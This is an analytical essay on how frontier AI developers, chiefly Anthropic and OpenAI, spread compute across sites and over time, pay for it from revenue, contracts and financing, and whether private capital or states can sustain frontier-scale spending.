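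*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the changes are so small. The training program stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, but the chips that generate rollouts use copies rounded to 16 bits, and most training adjustments are too small to alter the rounded number. In the models examined, only 1 to 3 percent of the rounded parameters changed at each step. Pretraining takes steps about a hundred times larger, so this saving doesn't carry over to it.

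Ruan and colleagues tested the idea on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with chips in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Sending a whole 8-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps link took 128 seconds, nearly three times as long as generating a batch of rollouts. Sending only the changes reduced the data 79-fold. The system came within 9 percent of the speed of a single data centre with very fast links. It also generated 21 to 59 percent more tokens per dollar than a reserved cluster, because the researchers could rent scattered chips by the hour. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction in data, of 32- to 54-fold and up to about 100-fold after compression, with no change to the training result.

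ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also generates rollouts away from the chips that do the updates. One reason is that companies buy chips in batches, so the ones best suited to inference may be in another data centre. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system ByteDance uses to send new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts. Chips in the remote data centre can copy the parameters from one another, so the system avoids sending them repeatedly over the slow link between data centres. This cut the time that remote chips spent waiting by a factor of up to 19.

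The update step is harder to split. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that a 32-billion-parameter model has 128 GB of corrections to its weights, so four clusters sharing the update would move hundreds of gigabytes each round. Developers therefore tend to keep the update in one place and spread generation across sites. This can distribute most of the work, since generation can take more than 90 percent of the time in RL, according to Ye and colleagues.

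### Training over the public internet

Some people hope volunteers and small companies could pool their chips over ordinary internet connections to train a frontier model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates this from training by large companies across their own data centres, because the two raise different problems for regulators.

The best-known attempt at RL over the internet came from Prime Intellect, an American start-up. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues describe two weeks of experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model. A trusted cluster updated the model, and outside contributors generated 4,096 rollouts per update. Sending out the 62 GB of new parameters took 14 minutes on average. An update took the trainers about 22 minutes, and contributors kept working with slightly outdated parameters in the meantime, so the training chips were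 rarely idle. The contributors' chips did about four times as much computation as the trainers'.

Anyone could join, so Prime Intellect had to check that contributors had really run the right model. Each contributor submitted a kind of fingerprint of its computation, which slowed its work by about 1 percent, and a trusted machine could usually verify the work within a minute. The model's score on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose only from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The starting model had already been through a lot of RL, which left little room for improvement. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the logistics work than that the method can produce a strong model. For its next and larger model, with 106 billion parameters, Prime Intellect used up to 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *INTELLECT-3* (2025),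 and Epoch AI notes that it ran this training in a centralised setting.

Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest frontier models of the time. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, which Epoch AI doubts. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4's pretraining used. Companies that can afford their own data centres have little reason to train this way, so they are unlikely to put large sums into it.

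### Moving one fleet between jobs

Developers can also spread work over time. Customers send more requests at some hours than at others, so a developer with enough chips for the busiest hour has spare ones the rest of the day. If it needs 100,000 chips at the peak but only 60,000 on average, the idle capacity is worth about $700 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, renting the chips for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining might cost about $430 million.

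RL can use this capacity because rollouts, like serving, are inference. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that keeps rollout models loaded on the same chips as the customers' models and activates them when there is room, while still meeting the response times promised to customers. The rollout models are loaded in advance because sending a model to another cluster can take up to 145 seconds even over fast links, and longer for larger models.

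Pretraining may be able to use spare chips too. The Google researchers simulated a day-night cycle with extra chips available for half of a small model's training. With twice as many chips during those periods, their method finished in 75 percent of the usual time, the shortest time possible with that many chips. Conventional training was no faster, because adding distant chips and synchronising with them took as much time as the chips saved.

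OpenAI showed how quickly a company can move chips between jobs when it shifted RL chips to work on other models in August 2026. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns its jobs to chips from four makers and several cloud companies, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its compute contracts last from one to 20 years, while a pretraining run takes a few months, so Anthropic can't be renting these chips for any particular run.

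Even OpenAI's largest run now takes up a limited part of its capacity. If OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the run used roughly a seventh of the company's capacity at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of its 2026 capacity. This estimate follows Epoch AI in counting each GB200 as about 2.5 of the older H100s. Companies can also rent out chips they do not need. SpaceX built its data centres for its own AI models but now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

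Several things limit this flexibility. Cloud companies serve Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on chips that the two labs may not be able to switch to research. Cloud companies also have AI products of their own, and Anthropic warns investors in its filing that these suppliers could put their own needs first. Anthropic has begun leasing capacity in data centres set up for it, partly to depend less on these suppliers.

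Chips are also becoming more specialised. Google's latest generation has one chip for training and another for inference and RL. A developer can easily switch the second between serving customers and running rollouts, but it would be a poor choice for pretraining. Using different machines for rollouts and training also causes problems. The model behind Composer 2 sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and small differences in arithmetic between the machines can change which sub-networks it picks. Cursor had to record those choices during the rollouts and repeat them in training.

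Being able to reassign chips also helps less when they are all in use. Since Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, it probably had few idle chips to reassign.

### What the gigawatt campuses are for

Companies are still concentrating chips at very large sites. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that these chips provided about 40 percent of all the compute Anthropic used. OpenAI and its partners planned to expand their Abilene site to 1.2 gigawatts, and the data centre company Crusoe has said a site it is building in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts.

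Companies have good reasons to prefer these campuses, even though evidence suggests that work can be spread out. A large site is simpler to run and has fewer links that can fail. It can also run any method that works across distant sites, and it might be the only place to run a future method that needs heavy communication. Epoch AI expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and to split runs between sites only when they run out of power in one place. That may happen soon in the United States, where the largest spare capacity Epoch AI found at any gas plant was about 800 megawatts, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months.

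A campus also does more than pretrain one model. According to TechInformed, Microsoft designed its linked sites to switch between pretraining, RL, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and the sites also support its Copilot products. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster would go to synthetic data and rollouts.

Only a small part of a developer's compute seems to need such tight links. If final runs take about 7 percent of Anthropic's compute and large experiments take twice that, about a fifth of its chips have to work as one large machine at any given time. Serving, rollouts and small experiments can run wherever there are enough chips for a copy of the model. Compute is therefore largely spread over many sites already, except for pretraining, which companies can split only between a few sites with excellent links. It is also spread over time, since a developer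 uses the same chips for many models and customers. But the developer still has to commit to the whole fleet for years, and the fleet costs far more than the largest run.

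## How revenue pays for frontier compute, and where it falls short

A developer can pay for its chips with money from customers, shareholders or lenders. Shareholders and lenders provide money because they expect future sales to repay them. Whether companies can afford the frontier therefore depends on their sales and on how long shareholders and lenders will cover any shortfall.

### When a developer funds itself

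A developer pays for its own research when

revenue − serving compute − other costs ≥ research compute

The other costs are mainly salaries, marketing and the share that cloud companies keep when they resell a model.

Anthropic nearly met this condition in the first half of 2026. It had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If the serving cost was all compute, the remaining $6.5 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to research. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so its total costs were about $17 billion, of which about $8 billion was not compute. That left $5.9 billion of revenue to pay for $6.5 billion of research compute.

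Anthropic did better than this in cash terms, because it pays its staff partly in shares, which count as a cost but use no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion. He also notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so five years of building models had used only about $10 billion of investors' money.

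Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months is a poor measure of how its business performed. The company had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the notes as a larger debt, although it paid out nothing.

Anthropic spent about 15 cents to serve each dollar of revenue, an 85 percent margin that Palazzolo cites in response to people who doubt the business in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But a margin that high gives rivals room to undercut Anthropic. If the company halved its prices, the same usage would bring in 50 cents instead of a dollar and still cost 15 cents to serve, so it would have to sell about 2.4 times as much to have the same amount left for research. Prices are already falling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*,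 reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### What a fourfold rise in compute requires

Research compute at the frontier does not stay the same from year to year. If it multiplies by g each year, and a developer wants to pay for next year's research out of this year's surplus, then

(revenue − serving compute − other costs) ÷ research compute ≥ g

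Anthropic's compute bill has been growing about fourfold a year, so to fund the next year's research itself, it would need a ratio of 4 between its earnings before research compute and its spending on research compute. In the first half of 2026 the ratio was 0.9 on the accounting figures and about 1.6 in cash. Anthropic's operations produced about $10 billion of cash before research compute, but four times the research compute would cost $26 billion over six months, so it could not have saved enough.

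Because Anthropic rents its chips, however, it pays for most of them as it uses them, so it mainly needs next year's revenue to cover next year's costs. If its compute grows fourfold, that compute will cost $35.8 billion in the first half of 2027. The revenue Anthropic needs to break even in that period depends on how its other costs change.

| Other costs, compared with first half of 2026 | Total costs, first half of 2027 | Revenue growth needed | Revenue needed, as a yearly rate |
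|---|---|---|---|
| stay the same | $43.8 billion | 2.7 times | $88 billion |
| double | $51.8 billion | 3.2 times | $104 billion |
| grow fourfold | $67.9 billion | 4.2 times | $136 billion |

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $65 billion in July. If it keeps growing 23 percent every three months, it will average about $113 billion in the first half of 2027, enough for the first two cases in the table but not the third.

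Revenue growth of 23 percent a quarter would not be enough for long. It multiplies revenue by 2.3 in a year, while keeping up with a fourfold yearly rise in compute takes growth of about 41 percent a quarter. If both trends continued, Anthropic would spend $143 billion on compute alone in the first half of 2028, more than the roughly $130 billion it would take in. Recorded revenue grew faster than Sacra's annualized figure, rising 47 percent in the third quarter, but the compute bill rose 78 percent.

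Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute costs in the year to September. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier, while compute costs were just under 5 times theirs. Anthropic could therefore afford a jump in compute in 2026 that it could not have paid for from sales in 2025. It is unclear how much of revenue's lead over compute costs Anthropic will keep in 2027.

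### Models that pay for themselves

In a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Dario Amodei explained how an AI company can lose more money every year even though each of its models makes a profit. In his example, which uses invented round numbers, each model costs ten times as much as the last and earns twice its cost the following year.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
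|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

If the company trained another $10 billion model in 2026 instead of a $100 billion one, it would take in $20 billion and make a $10 billion profit. On this account, the company loses money because it spends more on each new model, and the losses would end if that spending stopped growing.

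Anthropic's figures fit the account well. It spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it had $5.9 billion left after serving and all other costs, more than enough to cover that spending. The match is loose because some of what it sold in 2026 probably came from research it did that year.

Amodei's argument holds only if each model's cost includes its share of the experiments behind it, because final training runs are a small part of research compute.

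The argument also assumes that the next model will sell. Each model in his example costs ten times as much as the one before, so the loss on one failed model can exceed all earlier profits. The first two models make a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the third cost $10 billion and earned only $5 billion, the company would lose $5 billion, more than four times that profit.

Companies use so much research compute because they are preparing for next year's models and customers, so a developer that expected no more growth could move some of those chips to serving. In the first half of 2026, every dollar that Anthropic spent on serving brought in nearly $7. At that rate, it could have eliminated its operating loss by moving about $100 million of compute, less than 2 percent of what it spent on research. Even if the extra capacity had earned only $2 for each dollar, moving $350 million would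 have been enough.

This requires customers who want more than they are getting. Anthropic had such customers in March, when heavy Claude users hit their usage limits within minutes. It may have had fewer by autumn.

Moving chips out of research also damages later sales. If the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Denain estimates, a developer that stops improving its models will soon be selling something its rivals offer for a fifth of the price. Anthropic experienced a mild version of this in the third quarter, when its growth slowed. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when customers found that its models had become weaker in practice relative to OpenAI's. A developer can therefore reach a profit quickly by cutting research, but it probably can't stay profitable for long unless its rivals cut back too.

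OpenAI could not have reached a profit this way in 2025. Its revenue was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, whereas Anthropic spent $1.04 in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI had bought no research compute, it would have saved about $9 billion and still lost about $12 billion. If it had instead sold all of that capacity to customers, at the roughly $1.90 it earned per dollar of serving compute, it would have taken in another $17 billion and lost about $4 billion.

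OpenAI's 2024 models come closer to fitting Amodei's account. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue exceeded the cost of serving by about $6 billion, slightly more than the $5 billion it had spent on research compute in 2024. But the models lost money once salaries, marketing and all other costs are included.

The ratio of revenue to compute spending can change quickly, so one bad year does not settle whether OpenAI can fund itself. Anthropic's compute spending exceeded its revenue in 2025, but a few months later its revenue was twice its compute spending. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Covering that from sales would take nearly four times its 2025 revenue, before any other expenses.

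### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and returned to a loss of $567 million in the third. Compute rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

The company gives two main reasons for the loss. One is $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The other is the $5.0 billion of short-term compute.

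Anthropic does not say how much more its short-term compute cost than compute under its multi-year contracts, but the premium affects how worrying the quarter was. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion on long-term contracts, and compute would have taken 48 percent of revenue, as in the second quarter. In that case, Anthropic simply paid too much for half of its chips. If the premium was only 20 percent, compute would still have taken 53 percent of revenue at long-term prices, so Anthropic was also using more computing for each dollar of sales.

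Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity from data centres that other companies will run solely for it, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Dina cites TechCrunch's view that the fall in margins is more likely to be temporary than lasting. According to Nolan, the operating margin excluding share-based pay and the donations fell from 19 to 15 percent, but the profit rose slightly, so on that measure revenue still covered the company's costs. But Anthropic has to order the cheaper capacity years before it needs it, which brings a different risk.

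### Contracts that run to 2045

In December 2025, Amodei described the risk of arranging capacity years before knowing how much revenue it will bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If a developer orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in 2026 suggest that it ordered too little.

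Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because they cover different contracts and partly because the company kept signing more.

| Total | When published | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least $475 billion | 26 October | purchases from cloud companies only | Kahn |
| up to $750 billion | 21 October | cloud purchases, leases of chips from Broadcom, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Parekh |
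| about $800 billion | 28 October | a rounded total from the first public filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | all purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones and leases that have not yet begun | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | the same, updated | EconoTimes |

The $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic disclosed does not include another $150 to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Together they come to more than $1 trillion.

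These sums look less extreme when spread over time. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic will pay almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year. The payments for the first 12 months are about 3.2 times what Anthropic spent on compute in the previous 12, so it has already committed to most of another fourfold increase.

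By the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, according to Sacra, a fifth of what the company owes its suppliers over the next year alone. About 79 percent of its revenue comes from usage fees, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The five largest customers bring in about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic has been trying to move big customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending, in return for lower prices.

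A rough calculation shows how much trouble this could cause. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including $14.8 billion it could borrow. Its cash costs other than compute were running at about $18 billion a year. If it signs no more contracts and pays for all the existing ones, its payments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 would be about $117 billion a year if spread evenly.

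- If revenue stays at $80 billion a year, the money runs out in spring 2030.
- If revenue drops to $40 billion a year, the money runs out in autumn 2028.
- If revenue reaches $135 billion a year by October 2027, Anthropic can pay for everything it has signed without using its reserves.

The last figure is about 1.7 times Sacra's estimate for October 2026, and a company that more than doubled its revenue in a single quarter could plausibly reach it. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks annual revenue has to be higher still, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That is more realistic for a company that means to stay at the frontier, since it will have to sign more contracts, and payments will probably be larger in 2030 than in 2028. Williams sees a real possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation, in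 which case the company could struggle to pay.

The calculation also ignores that Anthropic could avoid bankruptcy by delaying some of its data centres, subletting capacity or renegotiating with suppliers, who would rather be paid late than have a customer go bankrupt. How much this would help depends on contract terms that are mostly secret, but some of the agreements require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use.

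### Lenders and shareholders

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, because lenders will cover what developers must build but cannot yet pay for. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year, it announced $50 billion of data centres in the United States. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and charge 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent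 on the largest protected part. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, for which Google gives support similar to Broadcom's.

Later events support Epoch on the near term. On 26 October, Anthropic's suppliers announced a second deal of the same kind, worth $63 billion, with Broadcom again promising to absorb losses. But most of this lending relies on the credit of Broadcom and Google, so it is much weaker evidence that lenders trust Anthropic itself. Broadcom and its partners want the arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. The first deal, for a little over one gigawatt, exposed Broadcom to losses of up to $29 billion. Twenty deals on those terms would expose it to more than half a trillion dollars, less whatever Anthropic and others had repaid by then. Broadcom's own lenders and shareholders might object well before its exposure grew that large.

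The arrangement also makes the companies financially dependent on one another. If Anthropic ever stopped paying, there would probably be a glut of AI chips, so the chips securing the loans would be worth least when lenders needed to sell them.

Shareholders are another source of money, but they grew warier during the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI spending and what they would earn from it, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value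 over October and November, according to calculations in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by going public, the most of any company. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading, 19 November, while the main US share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

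The sale brought in more than Anthropic owes under its contracts for the next 12 months. Adding the proceeds to the rough calculation above shows that Anthropic could pay everything it has signed for through 2030 if revenue stayed at $80 billion a year. Its yearly payments drop sharply after that. With revenue of $40 billion, the money would last until summer 2029. These dates are slightly optimistic because existing shareholders would also sell some of their own shares and keep the money, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

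So investors were still willing to back the most successful developer at a bad time for AI shares. This is reassuring for Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that they would back a developer with OpenAI's 2025 finances. A company can sell shares on these terms only while buyers expect its sales to keep growing, so a fall in revenue would probably cut off new money just when the company needed it.

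### Being allowed to sell, and choosing to

A developer that relies on sales depends on the government allowing them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and adds that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

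The interruption lasted 19 days. Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day in that quarter. If the two models brought in a third of that, an invented share, and no customers switched to its other models, Anthropic lost about $800 million in revenue, equal to most of a quarter's operating profit. It still reported a record quarter, so it could absorb a shock of this size.

A longer ban would be much harder to absorb. Losing a third of Anthropic's revenue for a whole quarter, at the July to September level, would cost $5.7 billion, more than twice its operating profit for those months even before deducting share-based pay and donations. Its compute bill would hardly change, because it owes most of that money regardless.

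Delays before release also reduce profit. Suppose a model sells for about a year before a better one replaces it, and the replacement arrives on schedule even if the model is late. In Amodei's example, a model that costs $1 billion brings in $2 billion in revenue that year. Because the developer spends the $1 billion either way, a three-month delay would cut profit by $500 million, or half, and a six-month delay would eliminate it.

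Developers sometimes hold back a model themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Because the delay was short and OpenAI could probably reuse much of the research, it is unlikely to have lost anything close to the model's full cost. But the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

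Anthropic faces similar choices. In its amended filing, it warned investors that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy treats AI as dramatically speeding up its own progress. Reaching that point could trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo. Anthropic also estimates that customers who break its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 to $2.3 billion, according to Sacra. Removing all of those customers would have more than doubled its operating loss for the period, unless it sold the freed capacity to someone else.

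The contracts make such decisions more expensive. Anthropic owes its suppliers an average of nearly $6 billion a month over the year to September 2027, whether or not it has a new model to sell.

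## What the shift does to the argument about states

The argument that only states will be able to pay for frontier AI rests on four premises. Some have held up much better than others, and the argument now depends mostly on the fourth, that there is a limit on private capital.

### Larger runs and a larger bill

OpenAI got from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mostly without larger pretraining runs but has since gone back to record-sized ones. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier therefore probably needs a larger pretraining run every so often, though not for every improvement.

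The cost of the largest run has kept rising, perhaps a little more slowly than the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues measured. GPT-4's run ended in August 2022 and cost about $40 million. OpenAI probably finished pretraining GPT-6 Astra in the spring of 2026. That run cost roughly $430 million at $2 a chip-hour, which implies growth of 1.9 times a year. The $430 million excludes RL and the higher rent of newer chips. Doubling it to allow for both gives 2.3 times a year.

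Developers' total compute bills have grown faster. OpenAI's was $6.8 billion in 2024 and is planned to reach about $50 billion in 2026, which is growth of 2.7 times a year, and Anthropic's is growing about fourfold a year. The affordability argument is therefore stronger when it is based on total spending instead of the cost of a single run. On this view, RL, experiments and researchers' own agents have added such large costs to pretraining that fewer companies can pay for them all. Even xAI, now part of SpaceX, has rented out its whole first data centre and part of its second to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year according to Epoch AI.

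The case that companies can afford the frontier without states starts with their sales. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales were running at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, as You and Bye report. Both companies rent chips for years, move them between many models and customers, and pay for most of them as they use them. The lenders behind Anthropic's first big batch of Google chips are also releasing the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, according to Epoch AI, so nobody had to raise the whole $34.5 billion before the first chip was working.

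This second case is the stronger one so far for the two leaders, because their sales in 2026 grew faster than their compute bills. They still pay for each model before it earns anything, but they now sell other models in the meantime. Long contracts bring back some of the old risk. A developer used to stake a few hundred million dollars on one training run, whereas Anthropic has now promised its suppliers hundreds of billions over two decades.

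The case that companies can afford the frontier is much weaker for those behind the leaders, because rising total costs reduce the number that can compete. But a frontier with three or four very large companies is still private, and states would be alone there only if those companies ran out of money too.

### Private and public money compared

Past public projects give an idea of how much a state might spend. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US output in its most expensive year, and NASA spent 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo programme. Epoch AI estimates that the same shares of today's economy would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

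Five American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course in June to make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts American data centre investment at around $800 billion this year and China's AI investment at $139 billion. The European Union plans seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026).

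| Spending | Amount in today's dollars |
|---|---|
| Five US technology companies, capital spending in 2026 | $770 billion |
| A project on the scale of Apollo's peak | $244 billion a year |
| Chinese companies, AI investment in 2026 | $139 billion |
| A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak | $122 billion a year |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, compute in 2026 | about $79 billion |
| EU gigafactories, whole programme | about $35 billion |

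The $79 billion is an estimate based on Anthropic's last quarter costing as much as its third. The technology companies' total includes data centres for advertising, ordinary cloud services and other businesses, so it overstates their spending on frontier AI. The two developers' figure is the fairer comparison, and it is already about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's peak. If OpenAI's bill triples again in 2027 and Anthropic's quadruples, together they will spend about $265 billion, more than Apollo.

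In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a US national AI project with $244 billion a year for three years, four fifths of it spent on hardware, could do a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. A second estimate assumed that the government would pool the AI hardware American companies were going to buy anyway, which would give it the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027.

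OpenAI alone may soon have most of the chips that Epoch AI imagined for the entire national project. It had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and its compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about 27 million. The company's own forecast for 2027 is lower, at a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12, OpenAI would have around 19 million.

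A government could still do things that OpenAI can't. OpenAI needs most of its chips for customers and experiments, while a national project could put every chip on one run for 100 days. The government could also get power equipment sooner by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of others. Power would be cheap by comparison, since Epoch AI thinks gas plants for the whole 7.4-gigawatt project might cost about $8 billion. Both advantages come from the government's authority, and they would exist even if companies had unlimited money.

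Epoch AI also gives reasons to doubt that the project would go so smoothly. A government might launch it during a crisis over Taiwan that kept Nvidia from delivering the chips. Each large increase in scale also requires test runs that must be done one after another, and extra money does little to speed them up.

### Where private growth would have to slow

Companies can pay for more than governments have ever spent on a comparable peacetime project, but they can't keep multiplying their spending forever. Epoch AI examined how long the leading developers could keep expanding by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share will double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five.

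The result depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If the two developers grew fivefold a year instead of fourfold, they would reach 80 percent in 2.7 years. If they grew fourfold but the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold, which Epoch AI considers within the likely range, they would reach it in 2.9 years. Other frontier developers want the same chips, so the real date is probably earlier in each case.

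After that, the leaders can grow only as fast as the world builds data centres. A dollar buys about 30 percent more AI compute each year, so

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ 1.3

Annual capital spending on AI may be about $1 trillion in 2027, a little under 1 percent of world output. This table shows what it would be in 2030 at different growth rates.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending needed | AI capital spending in 2030 | Share of today's world output |
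|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.1 times | $29 trillion | about 25% |
| 3 times | 2.3 times | $12 trillion | about 11% |
| 2.2 times | 1.7 times | $4.9 trillion | about 4% |
| 1.3 times | none | $1 trillion | under 1% |

The largest American technology companies have recently increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, which matches the third row. Private money could probably sustain that until the end of the decade if AI sales keep growing quickly. Fourfold growth in the world's compute could not last more than a year or two unless AI had already transformed the economy, as Epoch AI also concludes.

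There are already some signs of strain. The combined free cash flow of the same five companies, the cash left after their investments, fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. They raised $163 billion of net debt in those six months, compared with $90 billion in the whole of 2025. American providers also have about $1.2 trillion of data centre leases, more than $820 billion of that for leases that have not started, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026), which summarises a report by the credit rating agency Moody's. So the build-out already depends on lenders, who could become unwilling to lend more well before the arithmetic in the table becomes relevant.

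Construction times may slow the growth of compute before cost does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that data centres of more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build. Meta's Hyperion site is expected to take four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. A government would face most of the same delays.

Private capital therefore does limit how far AI spending can grow, but companies that reach the limit can keep spending a trillion dollars a year and advance the frontier more slowly. For the affordability argument to work, a state would have to spend more than that, and AI capital spending is already close to 3 percent of US output, more than three times the Apollo program's share. A country fighting for survival might do it, as the United States spent more than a third of its output on the military in 1944.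 In peacetime, companies have already passed the point where the argument expected states to take over.

### Countries whose developers earn little

All of this applies to American companies. China has good models and large technology companies, but its developers earn far less from AI. Its six leading firms take in about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue from AI, according to Epoch AI. 张 gives the annual rates behind this figure in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. ByteDance earns about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out what AI adds to the companies' other businesses.

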